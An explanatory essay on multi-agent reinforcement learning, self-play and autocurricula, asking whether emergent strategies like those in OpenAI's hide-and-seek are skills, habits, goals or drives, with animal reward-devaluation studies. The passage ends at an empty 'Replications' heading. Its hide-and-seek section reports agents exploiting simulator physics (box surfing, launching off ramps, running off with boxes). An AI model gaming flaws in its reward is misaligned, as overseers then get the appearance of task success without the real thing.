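# Emergent Strategies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: New Skills or New Drives?

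## Reinforcement learning, self-play and autocurricula

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much of a numerical reward as possible. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment, as opponents, teammates or both. Researchers have given such agents simple objectives in simulated worlds, such as winning a match or staying out of sight, and the agents have arrived at strategies that nobody designed. The best-known example is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), where hiders built shelters out of boxes and seekers used ramps to get in. Observers easily start talking about what the hiders want, and whether that is more than a figure of speech depends partly on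 what training does to an agent.

### Policy, reward, return and value

At every time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its rule for picking is its policy, usually written $\pi(a|s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In most of the experiments that matter here the policy is a neural network. After each action the environment sends back a number, the reward, according to a formula that the designers wrote beforehand. Training aims at the sum of rewards over time and counts later ones for less. This sum is the discounted return:

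$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

An agent stands at a fork. If it turns left, it immediately gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If it turns right, it gets nothing for two steps and a reward of 2 on the third. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, turning left has a return of 1 and turning right has a return of $0.9^2 \times 2 = 1.62$, so the best policy turns right. With $\gamma = 0.5$, turning right has a return of only 0.5, so the best policy turns left, even though the environment is the same.

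The value function gives the expected return from a situation under a given policy. If the agent still turns left or right at random, the value of the fork is 1.31, halfway between the two returns. A place can have high value purely because of where it leads. One step into the corridor, the value is 1.8, even though the agent has received no reward there and will receive none on the next step.

In simplified terms, the agent learns by trying a turn and comparing the return with the 1.31 that the value function predicted. The right turn returns 0.31 more than predicted, so the training algorithm adjusts the network to make that turn more probable, while a left turn returns 0.31 less and becomes less probable. This difference between the return and the prediction is the advantage, $A_t$, and the adjustment follows the direction $A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for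 the network's weights. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm used to train the hide-and-seek agents, adds a limit on how far one update can move the policy.

The training algorithm uses reward to change the network's weights. Once trained, the network can choose actions without receiving any reward, and nothing in the procedure requires it to represent the reward internally. The value function may also be unnecessary after training. Baker and colleagues used one network to choose actions and a separate one to predict returns, and they used the second only during training. During play, each agent acted on its own observations and memory. An agent's motives therefore can't be inferred from the reward formula alone.

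### Self-play

When other agents share the environment, they become part of the task. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, used self-play in the 1990s, and the method became famous with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Specialists had thought such play was at least ten years away, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026).

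The attraction is that the opponent is always about as good as the learner. To see why this matters, suppose that a win pays 1, a loss pays 0, and the agent wins with probability $p$. The variance of the outcome is $p(1-p)$. Against a hopeless opponent $p$ is close to 1, nearly every game ends the same way whatever the agent does, and the advantages shrink towards zero: there is hardly anything in the results to separate good actions from bad. Against an unbeatable opponent the same happens at the other end. The variance peaks at $p = 0.5$, between equals. (It is only a proxy. Two players tossing a coin also win half the time each, and they learn nothing.)

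Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) argued in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that an agent at any skill level faces the right degree of challenge when its environment is full of equally skilled agents. They built four contests for simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies. In the sumo contest, an agent received +1000 for knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring, and −1000 for a loss or a draw. The sumo arena was a bare disc, yet across the four contests the agents learned to block, duck, tackle and fool their opponents. These behaviours were far more complex than the environments because most of the difficulty came from the opponent.

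In self-play, the reward can stay flat while skill increases. In a symmetrical game against an exact copy of itself, an agent wins half the decided games throughout training. The formula for reward also stays the same, but the behaviour needed to earn reward changes.

The "perfect curriculum" of self-play, as Bansal and colleagues called it, did need help in two places. A humanoid that cannot yet stand will practically never win a contest by flailing at random, so at the start they paid the agents at every step for basics such as moving forward and staying upright. They then faded this payment out:

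$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{I}[t=T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the early reward, $R$ is the reward for the result at the final step $T$, and $\alpha_t$ falls steadily to zero. In a typical run the early reward lasted for 10–15% of training. When each agent trained against the latest version of its rival, one tended to pull ahead early and the other never recovered. Drawing the opponent at random from older versions gave steadier training and more robust policies.

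More recent evidence instead favors training against the current policy over training against saved earlier versions. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, a 2026 study of a card game, compared the two. Agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization won 43.5% of the time against a fixed rule-based player called Smart if they had trained against the current policy, and 40.6% if they had trained against earlier versions. With a second learning method, agents that had trained only against Smart did slightly worse against it (29.9%) than agents that had trained only against themselves (32.5%). The gaps are small, but they fit the idea that agents learn more from a changing opponent of the right strength than from a fixed one, even when they are tested against the fixed one. These results may conflict with the sumo work less than they seem to. Bansal and colleagues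 trained opponents in pairs with separate learning for each, so one could get ahead of the other, which cannot happen when a single policy plays its own copy.

### Autocurricula

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that someone has arranged to make learning easier. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) coined the term "autocurriculum" for a "self-generated sequence of challenges" that arises when several adaptive units keep adapting to one another. An adaptive unit can be a learning agent, an evolving species or a whole society. A challenge is any change that alters how well the unit's current policy does relative to the alternatives, so it can be an opportunity as well as a threat.

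Leibo and colleagues give the example of a person playing Go alone on the usual 19 by 19 grid, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and after finding it the player has nothing more to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, every white stone blocks some expansion of black territory, and the game becomes one that has occupied people for millennia. Leibo and colleagues thought that much of AI research was stuck in the lone player's position, because an agent could become only as clever as its environment required and researchers had to build each richer environment by hand. They called this bottleneck the "problem problem".

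They sorted challenges by where they come from. An exogenous challenge comes from outside the unit, as when a rival changes strategy and the unit's best response changes too. An endogenous challenge arises inside a unit made of parts, when those parts compete or fail to coordinate. Cancer is an example in a body. An example in a village might be the overgrazing of a common pasture, where each herder gains by adding animals but everyone loses the grass. Solving an endogenous challenge tends to create another. If the village punishes overgrazing, someone has to do the enforcing, and each villager would rather leave it to someone else. The label also depends on the level of analysis. Two hiders who get in each other's way pose an endogenous challenge to their team, but each is an exogenous challenge to the other. A single agent with no competing parts faces only exogenous challenges.

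Reinforcement learning textbooks treat exploration as something an agent must trade off against using what already works. Leibo and colleagues describe "exploration by exploitation", in which the agent keeps following its best current estimate and ends up somewhere new because its environment has changed. New behaviour can therefore appear in an agent that has no preference for novelty.

An autocurriculum can also cycle without making progress. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by playing against its own latest version. It starts with rock, then learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, yet the agent is no better after a million turns than it was at the start, so beating the previous version is poor evidence of progress. Leibo and colleagues warn that richer games can also cycle if new generations forget how to beat old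 strategies, because those strategies can then return.

The usual remedy is to keep old versions of the agent as opponents. Fictitious self-play trains the agent against an even mixture of all its past policies. In rock-paper-scissors, once the pool holds equal shares of the three moves, no move does better than another and the cycling stops. However, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that the agent spends many games on opponents it surpassed long ago. Prioritised fictitious self-play refines the method by picking an old opponent $B$ for agent $A$ with a probability proportional to $f(\mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } B])$. One choice is $f(x) = x(1-x)$, the same expression as the variance above. If the agent beats three old versions 95%, 50% and 10% of the time, it meets them in about 12%, 65% and 23% of its games.

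Some forgetting is harmless. During training, AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, rediscovered several standard corner sequences of human Go and later dropped some of them for new variations, presumably better ones. Other animals also face rivals, but human culture accumulates inventions. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that this is because long cultural memory keeps people from cycling through the same strategies.

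### Open-endedness

The rock-paper-scissors agent keeps changing and never produces anything new. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave a definition that separates the two. A system turns out a sequence of artifacts, for instance the successive policies of an agent in training, and an observer tries to predict them. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the artifacts up to time $t$. The system is novel if, for an observer whose knowledge stops at any time $t$, there is always a less predictable artifact further on:

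$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. A television showing random static is not novel, because the observer soon learns the statistics of static and then has nothing more to discover. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary channels, it is not learnable, because past channels don't help predict the next. The rock-paper-scissors loop is also not novel, because after a few turns anyone can predict the next move.

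AlphaGo is open-ended to a human expert. Its successive policies made moves that professionals found improbable, and although professionals improved by studying them, later policies still beat them. It would not be open-ended to an oracle that already knew perfect play, because no policy would be novel, or to an average club player, because the later policies would be too strange to learn. Open-endedness therefore depends on the observer as well as the system, and it usually lasts only until there is nothing new to learn in the game or the network cannot improve further. An open-ended system can still have simple weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues note that other researchers found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, the more general successor of AlphaGo Zero.

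The definition covers what a process produces and how it looks from outside, but not whether anything inside the process pursues novelty or any other goal.

### What "emergent" means, and the question it raises

Here, a strategy is emergent if training produced it because it raised the reward, but no term in the reward specified it and no designer programmed it. The ducking and tackling in the contests of Bansal and colleagues were emergent by this definition. The goalkeeper's habit of staying on its feet in their penalty shoot-out was not, because they gave the goalkeeper an extra reward of 500 if it made a successful defence and was still standing at the end.

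An emergent strategy can still be explained. Baker and colleagues expected the hide-and-seek agents to stop inventing strategies at a certain stage and were surprised when two more followed, but they could trace the first of these to a detail of how their simulator let agents move. Their failure to foresee it is a fact about them as much as about the agents.

Such an explanation leaves unclear what the agent has acquired. The reward in hide-and-seek stayed the same while the behaviour changed repeatedly. Each new behaviour may have been a new ability that the agent could use when it earned reward. Training may also have produced drives, meaning standing dispositions to seek some kind of outcome even when it no longer earns reward. As long as the outcome and the reward go together, the two possibilities lead to the same behaviour. The agent at the fork turns right every time, whether it has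 learned how to reach the reward or has come to seek corridors. To distinguish the two, one would have to move the reward and see which way the agent turns.

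## What separates a skill from a habit, a goal and a drive

Psychologists have run a version of that test on animals for decades. They leave the reward where it is but spoil it, then watch whether the animal keeps working for it.

### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then taught one group to dislike the lever's food and a control group to dislike the free food. They did this by pairing the food with illness caused by an injection of lithium chloride (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had learned to dislike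 the lever's food pressed less than the control group.

The control rats had developed an equally strong aversion to a food, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn there that pressing it now produced something they disliked. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad.

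Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it stops when its outcome loses its value, and they test for this with a procedure called outcome devaluation. According to Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, an animal's behaviour is goal-directed only if the animal knows what the action leads to and wants that outcome when it chooses.

An agent can pass the test without planning ahead. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a shortcut called the successor representation, a stored record $M$ of how much discounted time the agent will spend in each later situation. The value of an action $a$ is then

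$$Q(a) = \sum_{s'} M(a,s')\,R(s')$$

where $R(s')$ is the reward in situation $s'$. For the agent at the fork, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the far end of the corridor has a weight of 0.81. If the agent learns that the reward there has fallen from 2 to 1, the right turn is worth only 0.81, less than the 1 on the left. The agent changes direction after one multiplication, without imagining the corridor at all.

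After enough practice, rats can keep pressing a lever for a pellet that they would refuse if someone offered it, which is the usual sign of a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which the amount of practice did not by itself determine whether a habit formed. When a lever worked only during a 30-second tone, pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although around 360 can be enough to form a habit when the lever works all the time. Habits did form when every tone brought food, but not when only half the tones did. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its result is predictable. Millions of practice games are therefore, by themselves, poor evidence that a network's behaviour is habitual.

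It is harder to produce such habits in people. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), de Wit and colleagues tried five times to induce them by overtraining healthy volunteers, and failed each time. Even a volunteer who keeps responding after the reward is devalued may not be acting out of habit. Du, Krakauer and Haith (2022), in *The relationship between habits and motor skills in humans*, point out that the volunteer may never have cared about the "reward", or may be responding for another incentive that the experimenter left intact. So an action that stops after devaluation is good evidence of goal-direction, but one that continues is weaker evidence of habit.

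### Four definitions

A skill is an ability to produce a result when needed, whatever purpose it serves. Du and colleagues similarly define a skill as "an acquired capability to successfully achieve a task goal". In their example, making a perfect espresso is a skill, whereas drinking coffee whenever one sits down to write is a habit. A barista who detests coffee can still have the skill of making it.

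A habit is a response that a situation keeps triggering even when the result no longer matters. For example, a writer at her desk pours a fourth cup of coffee even though three have already made her jittery.

An instrumental goal is an outcome that an agent pursues only because it leads to something else, and drops when it no longer does. For example, the writer sets off to buy coffee beans and turns back when she remembers that she has a full bag in the cupboard.

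A drive is a lasting internal disposition to seek or maintain a kind of outcome, by varied means, even when this no longer serves the training reward. People have no exact counterpart to a training reward, but a craving for caffeine comes close to a drive. A writer with this craving goes to a café if her coffee machine breaks, and buys cola if the café is closed, even though she would be better off sleeping.

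Real behaviour mixes skills, habits, goals and drives. A skilled routine can include habits, as when someone who has rearranged the icons on their phone still taps the old spot. *Associations do not energize behavior* recounts how the psychologist Kurt Lewin separated habits that serve a need from habits of mere execution. A cocaine addict who sniffs a substitute powder when there is no cocaine shows both kinds of habit at once.

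### From Hull's drives to "wanting"

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that a bodily need, such as the need for food, creates an inner state called a drive, which pushes the animal to act. Drive theorists typically considered this state unpleasant. Eating reduces the drive, and this reduction is the reward, so the animal learns to repeat whatever led to it. Drive theories dominated research on motivation until the 1970s, and Berridge (2018) recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* why they declined.

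In the 1960s, researchers found places in the brain where an electric current made rats start eating, and the same rats would work to switch the current on. If hunger motivated eating by being unpleasant, the rats should have avoided a current that increased it. Relieving the need for food was also a weak reward. In some studies, rats that could press a bar to send food straight to their stomachs did not press at all. In others, they pressed but took in only about 30% of their normal calories. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein went on eating their usual meals and became obese.

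According to the theory that largely replaced Hull's, internal states such as hunger work mainly by making particular things, and the cues that predict them, more attractive. In one experiment that Berridge describes, rats learned that a lever coming out of the wall meant a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats of sodium overnight, which had never happened to them before. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt again. Their internal state had changed, but they had learned nothing new about the lever.

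Berridge calls this pull "wanting" and separates it from "liking", the pleasure of getting the thing. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, no longer "wanted" to eat, but their facial reactions to sweet tastes were normal. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, doubts that the two are so separate. In his theory, genes specify certain objects as goals, and the same specification explains both why an animal works to get the object and its emotion when it does. On either view, experimenters can measure how hard an animal pursues something without first determining what it feels.

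The definition of a drive given above keeps this tradition's idea of a standing disposition but leaves out the unpleasant urge, and it doesn't imply any feeling. Some writers on AI, such as the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in his work on "basic AI drives", use the word more loosely for any tendency that would help with most goals. By the definitions here, such a tendency is an instrumental goal unless the agent keeps it after it has stopped helping.

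### Intrinsic motivation

People are intrinsically motivated when they do something for its own sake, such as solving a crossword for fun. In machine learning, intrinsic motivation usually means a reward that the program computes from its own internal state, often from how much it is learning, rather than from success at an outside task.

*Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) gives an example. The reward there depends on a divergence $D$, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which shrinks as the agent gains knowledge:

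$$R = D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}}$$

The agent gets the most reward where it is learning fastest and none where it has stopped learning, such as in a place it already knows thoroughly. If $D$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in one round and from 0.5 to 0.45 in the next, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.05.

Intrinsic motivation, in this technical sense, describes where the reward comes from. A drive is something that the trained agent has or lacks, and an intrinsic reward does not necessarily produce a drive for knowledge. Like points for winning a match, it does not determine what the trained network will pursue. An agent that earned this reward might learn only a habit of moving along walls, if that had usually led it to new rooms. A drive to explore might also develop in an agent that earned reward only for winning, if exploring had usually come before a win.

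### Why an agent may not pursue its reward

The distinction applies to every kind of reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people wrongly assume a trained agent will seek reward itself. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash and cans, so training strengthens the computations that lead to putting trash away, not any computation aimed at the button. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it may have no reason to press it.

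Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Such a person would choose the rewarding effect of pizza without the pizza over pizza without that effect. The definition depends on what the agent chooses, so an agent could fit it without explicitly representing reward.

One objection is that training selects only for reward. A robot that pursues trash will lose reward whenever something else would earn more, and training will then correct it. If training is long and varied enough, only the pursuit of reward should remain. Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in every training room, agents that seek red objects do exactly as well as agents that seek reward.

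That answer works only as long as the red object and the reward keep appearing together. With broader training, fewer things consistently accompany the reward, and Turner allows that if an agent has many different tasks, all of them might strengthen its reward-focused computations. The argument also doesn't cover a program that plans by calculating the reward of each option and taking the highest, since that program is built to pursue reward. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. The hide-and-seek agents were trained with one of these methods, Proximal Policy Optimization, so the argument applies to them. It removes a reason to assume that they pursue reward, but it doesn't establish what they pursue instead.

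Whether an agent acts from habit has to be tested in its behaviour, even if it was trained with a model-free algorithm. Neuroscientists have often modelled habits as model-free learning and goal-directed action as planning with a model, which would make everything such an agent does a habit. But *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts question this pairing and trace habits to repetition instead. A large network with memory can also do a good deal of computation between an observation and an action, whatever algorithm trained it.

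### Four tests

Suppose that an agent regularly brings about some result. Four questions help to establish what kind of disposition lies behind it:

1. Does the behaviour continue when its result no longer pays?
2. Will the agent reach the same result by new means?
3. Will it give up reward for the result?
4. Does the pursuit rise and fall with an internal state, such as deprivation?

| | 1. Continues without pay | 2. New means | 3. Gives up reward | 4. Varies with internal state |
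|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | The ability remains, but its use depends on the end it serves | Sometimes, if the ability is broad | No | No |
| Habit | Yes, at least for a while | No, the same response recurs | It may lose reward, but not for the sake of the result | Little |
| Instrumental goal | No, once the agent can tell | Yes | Only if the end behind it is worth the loss | Only if the end behind it does |
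| Drive | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to some price | Usually in animals, but not required |

No single column identifies a drive. Habits also pass the first test and instrumental goals pass the second, so an agent must pass both together by finding new means to a result that is no longer rewarded. The third test is needed because an agent with no better option may keep pursuing the result without giving anything up. Passing the fourth makes a disposition more like hunger or thirst, but one that never fluctuates could still meet the definition.

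The rows also separate these categories more cleanly than real behaviour does. *Bad habits–good goals?* (2024), a meta-analysis of research on habits and alcoholism, places any given response on a continuum between habit and goal-directed control. An agent might find one new way to reach a result but miss another.

### A hider with no seekers

A hider trained in hide-and-seek may learn to lock ramps in place so that seekers cannot use them to get into its shelter. If an experimenter then puts it in an arena with ramps and boxes but no seekers, locking a ramp makes no difference to its reward, because there is nobody to see it.

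If the hider ignores the ramps when there are no seekers in the arena, it has no drive to lock them. Locking was a skill, and a locked ramp was at most an instrumental goal. This doesn't rule out a drive to stay out of sight, which locking the ramps served, because a hider with that drive would have no reason to act on it without seekers.

If a hider locks the ramps when no seekers are present, the cause could be a habit, a drive or a precaution against seekers that might arrive later. The experimenter can make precaution less plausible by letting the hider see that the arena is sealed, provided it has learned what that means. She can then disable the lock. A hider acting out of habit will keep trying to lock the ramps or do nothing further, while one with a drive to keep ramps out of use might drag them into a corner or wall them in with boxes. She has to run this test without seekers, because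 a hider that only wanted to stay hidden would also look for other ways to block the ramps if seekers were coming.

The third test requires something else that the hider has learned to collect for reward, such as pellets that vanish after a few seconds. If the hider deals with the ramps first and loses one pellet, that could still be habit. The experimenter can raise the number of pellets until the hider leaves the ramps alone, then check whether it also gives up pellets when it has to block the ramps by an unfamiliar method. If it repeatedly gives up pellets to block the ramps in different ways, its behavior would be much harder to explain as habit.

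The fourth test suits this agent poorly, because a hider has no obvious counterpart to hunger unless its designers give it an energy level that falls over time. Its memory might still hold something similar. To check, the experimenter could keep ramps out of the arena for different lengths of time and see whether the hider locks them sooner after a longer absence. Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because a long wait also changes other things in the network's memory.

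### Why changing the reward formula is not enough

A simpler test would be to leave the arena as it is and stop rewarding the hider for staying hidden, but with a trained network this would usually show nothing. The network's weights are fixed and its observations normally don't include the reward, so it would receive the same inputs as before, respond in the same way, and "fail" the devaluation test whatever it was pursuing. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* distinguishes agents, which only choose actions once training has ended, from people, who choose and learn at the same time.

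Rats can have a milder form of this problem. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever, in sequence, for sugar water. They gave half the rats lithium chloride, which made them ill, straight after the sugar session, and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In the next day's test, the first group did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In a further experiment, the first action also declined once the rats had tasted the sugar again and found it unpleasant. The psychologist Robert Rescorla had found an effect without this second taste, and Balleine and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the action was to the food. Some of a rat's behaviour can therefore look habitual when it isn't, until the rat has experienced the new value.

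An experimenter could resume training the network with the new reward, but this would start to remove the behaviour under study. It is better to change something the agent observes, as the CoinRun experiments did by moving a coin in a platform game. Removing the seekers also does this, although a hider might behave oddly in an empty arena simply because it never encountered one in training.

Adams and Dickinson's design suggests a way around this. The hider could first play in arenas without ramps, where a blue floor always means that no seekers will come and that it should collect pellets instead of hiding. In separate games with ordinary floors, it would learn to lock ramps against seekers. The test would then combine a blue floor with ramps for the first time. If the hider left the ramps alone, it would have put the two lessons together, as the rats did. If it locked them, it might not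 have applied the lesson about the floor to arenas with ramps, so the experimenter would need to check whether it had stopped hiding.

Such checks can narrow the possibilities, but *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* cautions that an agent's behaviour alone rules out few explanations, and relies on interventions to rule out more. Artificial networks suit this because experimenters can read and change their internal values directly. If they found activity in the hider's network that tracked unlocked ramps, they could suppress it and see whether the dragging and walling-in stopped along with the locking.

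## Tool use in OpenAI's hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, an AI company, trained real counterparts of the imaginary hider. After roughly 110 million games, those hiders began to lock ramps where seekers couldn't use them, although no part of their reward was tied to ramps.

### The game

Two teams of one to three spherical agents play in a physics simulator, in an arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and some fixed walls. At each step an agent can push itself along the floor, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees objects and other agents only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view. It also has 30 sensors that measure distances all around it.

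A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and no one earns any reward. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Each hider earns 144 points if the whole team stays hidden to the end, but a single hider who stays in view can reduce every hider's total to −144. The only other reward term is a −10 penalty for leaving an 18-metre square.

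### Six strategies

Over roughly the first 25 million games, the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run. The hiders then began to build forts during the preparation phase by dragging boxes together or against walls and locking them. Once seekers are good at chasing, they soon see a hider in the open, but they cannot move or unlock a box that the hiders have locked. Hiders on the same team often fetched one box each.

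About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in. Fetching a ramp became useful only once the hiders were sitting still behind walls, because it would have wasted time against hiders who ran away.

The hiders had an answer within another 10 million games. During the preparation phase they dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena, locked them there and built their fort well away from them. Time spent on ramps is time lost for building, so hiders had no reason to do this while seekers left the ramps alone. (The timings are approximate. Elsewhere Baker and colleagues give 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, for reaching this stage with their default settings.)

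The team expected this to be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. For about 270 million games, more than twice as long as all the earlier stages combined, the team seemed to be right. Then, at around 380 million games, seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The team called this box surfing. It works because agents in this simulator move by applying a force to themselves, even when they aren't touching the ground, and any object they have grabbed moves with them. A seeker standing on a box can therefore grab it and propel them both across the floor. This became useful once the ramps were locked, because seekers could no longer move one to the fort.

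The hiders responded by locking every box they were not using before they built, which some writers read as acquiring resources. This strategy emerged after 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Locking the boxes and building within 96 steps takes a lot of work. Teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider, but one or two hiders often ran out of time. This is probably why the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had found the defence. Reward was therefore a poor guide to the stages, so Baker and colleagues tracked them by how much the agents moved and locked boxes and ramps across three training runs.

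The OpenAI researchers think the game is bounded and probably won't produce a seventh strategy. They were wrong about the fourth and could be wrong again, although a seeker surrounded by locked objects has far fewer options. If they are right, hide-and-seek is not open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' definition, because new behaviours eventually stop appearing.

### What the designers supplied

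The reward has no term for objects, so everything the agents did with boxes and ramps was emergent in the sense used here, though only some of it surprised the team. Quanta Magazine reported that the first four stages did not. Baker said of box surfing, however, that "we were not expecting that to happen", and OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

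The designers also provided a ramp that agents could climb, a preparation phase in which hiders could build undisturbed, and locks that the other team couldn't open. If seekers could unlock the hiders' boxes, a fort would hold only until a seeker reached it. Baker and colleagues report that even smaller choices, such as the minimum number of elongated boxes or giving each agent its own locks instead of locks shared by the team, could greatly increase the number of games needed for training. The agents also received each object as a separate item with its position, speed and size, so they never had to learn to recognise a box in an image.

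The designers also ruled out some strategies. Packt Hub, a technology news site, relayed OpenAI's list of other behaviors the agents had shown. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran with it endlessly. Hiders also exploited the simulator's contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned to launch themselves by running at a ramp against a wall at the right angle. A penalty of −10 stopped the endless running, but the designers left in box surfing, which exploits the simulator just as much, and it became the fifth stage. The six stages therefore partly reflect which exploits the designers chose to block.

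### When fewer strategies appeared

Baker and colleagues found that the sequence depended on variety in the arenas. They held the batch size constant and randomised less and less:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
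| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Two of the settings that stopped at two stages had random starting positions. In those settings, the hiders never built forts. They ran away and held boxes in front of them as movable shields.

Baker and colleagues take the table as evidence that randomness helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of random walls from the effect of having walls at all. All the losses come in arenas without walls, and hiders use walls to build shelters. A hider who can close off a corner with two boxes needs more of them in an open field, and a lone hider has nobody to help carry them. With random walls, there were no losses even when the number and shape of the boxes were fixed and one hider played against one seeker. The table would be easier to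 interpret if it included a row with walls in fixed positions.

A simpler arena comes close to that. It has two boxes, one ramp, and a room in one corner with one or two doors. Only the position of the doors varies. The agents reached four stages there, two fewer than in the full environment, as OpenAI also noted. Ramps can't be locked in this version, so the hiders pulled the ramp into the room before blocking the doors. In one game, a hider fetched the ramp while its teammate dragged a box out of a corner and passed it over.

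The amount of experience used for each update also mattered. Each update averaged over a batch of short excerpts of play, by default 64,000 excerpts of ten steps each. Halving the batch to 32,000 made little difference to the number of games needed, though training took longer. With 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach ramp defence in the number of games allotted, though they might have with more. Baker and colleagues note that a tool is useful only after a very specific set of actions, so a small batch may contain hardly any successes to learn from.

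The value function was just as important, and the arithmetic of training suggests why. Hiders build while nothing pays, so the algorithm has to connect a box locked on the first step with rewards that start 96 steps later. It estimates the advantage of an action from a sum of later surprises:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

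Here $V$ is the value function, $\delta_t$ is the difference between its prediction and the updated estimate one step later, and $\lambda$ is a second discount that reduces noise. With $\gamma = 0.998$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a $\delta$ 96 steps later counts for only 0.6% of its size, so most of the credit for locking a box must come from earlier changes in the predicted value. If the value function predicts −20 for a fort with a gap and +10 for a closed one, closing the gap immediately produces a $\delta$ of about +30, without any reward.

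For this to work, the value function has to assign a high value to a good fort. Baker and colleagues gave it information about the whole arena, including what lay behind walls. When they limited its input to what the agent itself could see, agents trained with the same amount of compute never got past ramp use. The limited input may not show, for example, whether a teammate has closed the far side of the fort. The trained agents play without the value function, which assigned value to locked boxes during training, so the policy keeps only a tendency to lock them. It may or may not also represent a locked box internally as worth having.

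### Replications

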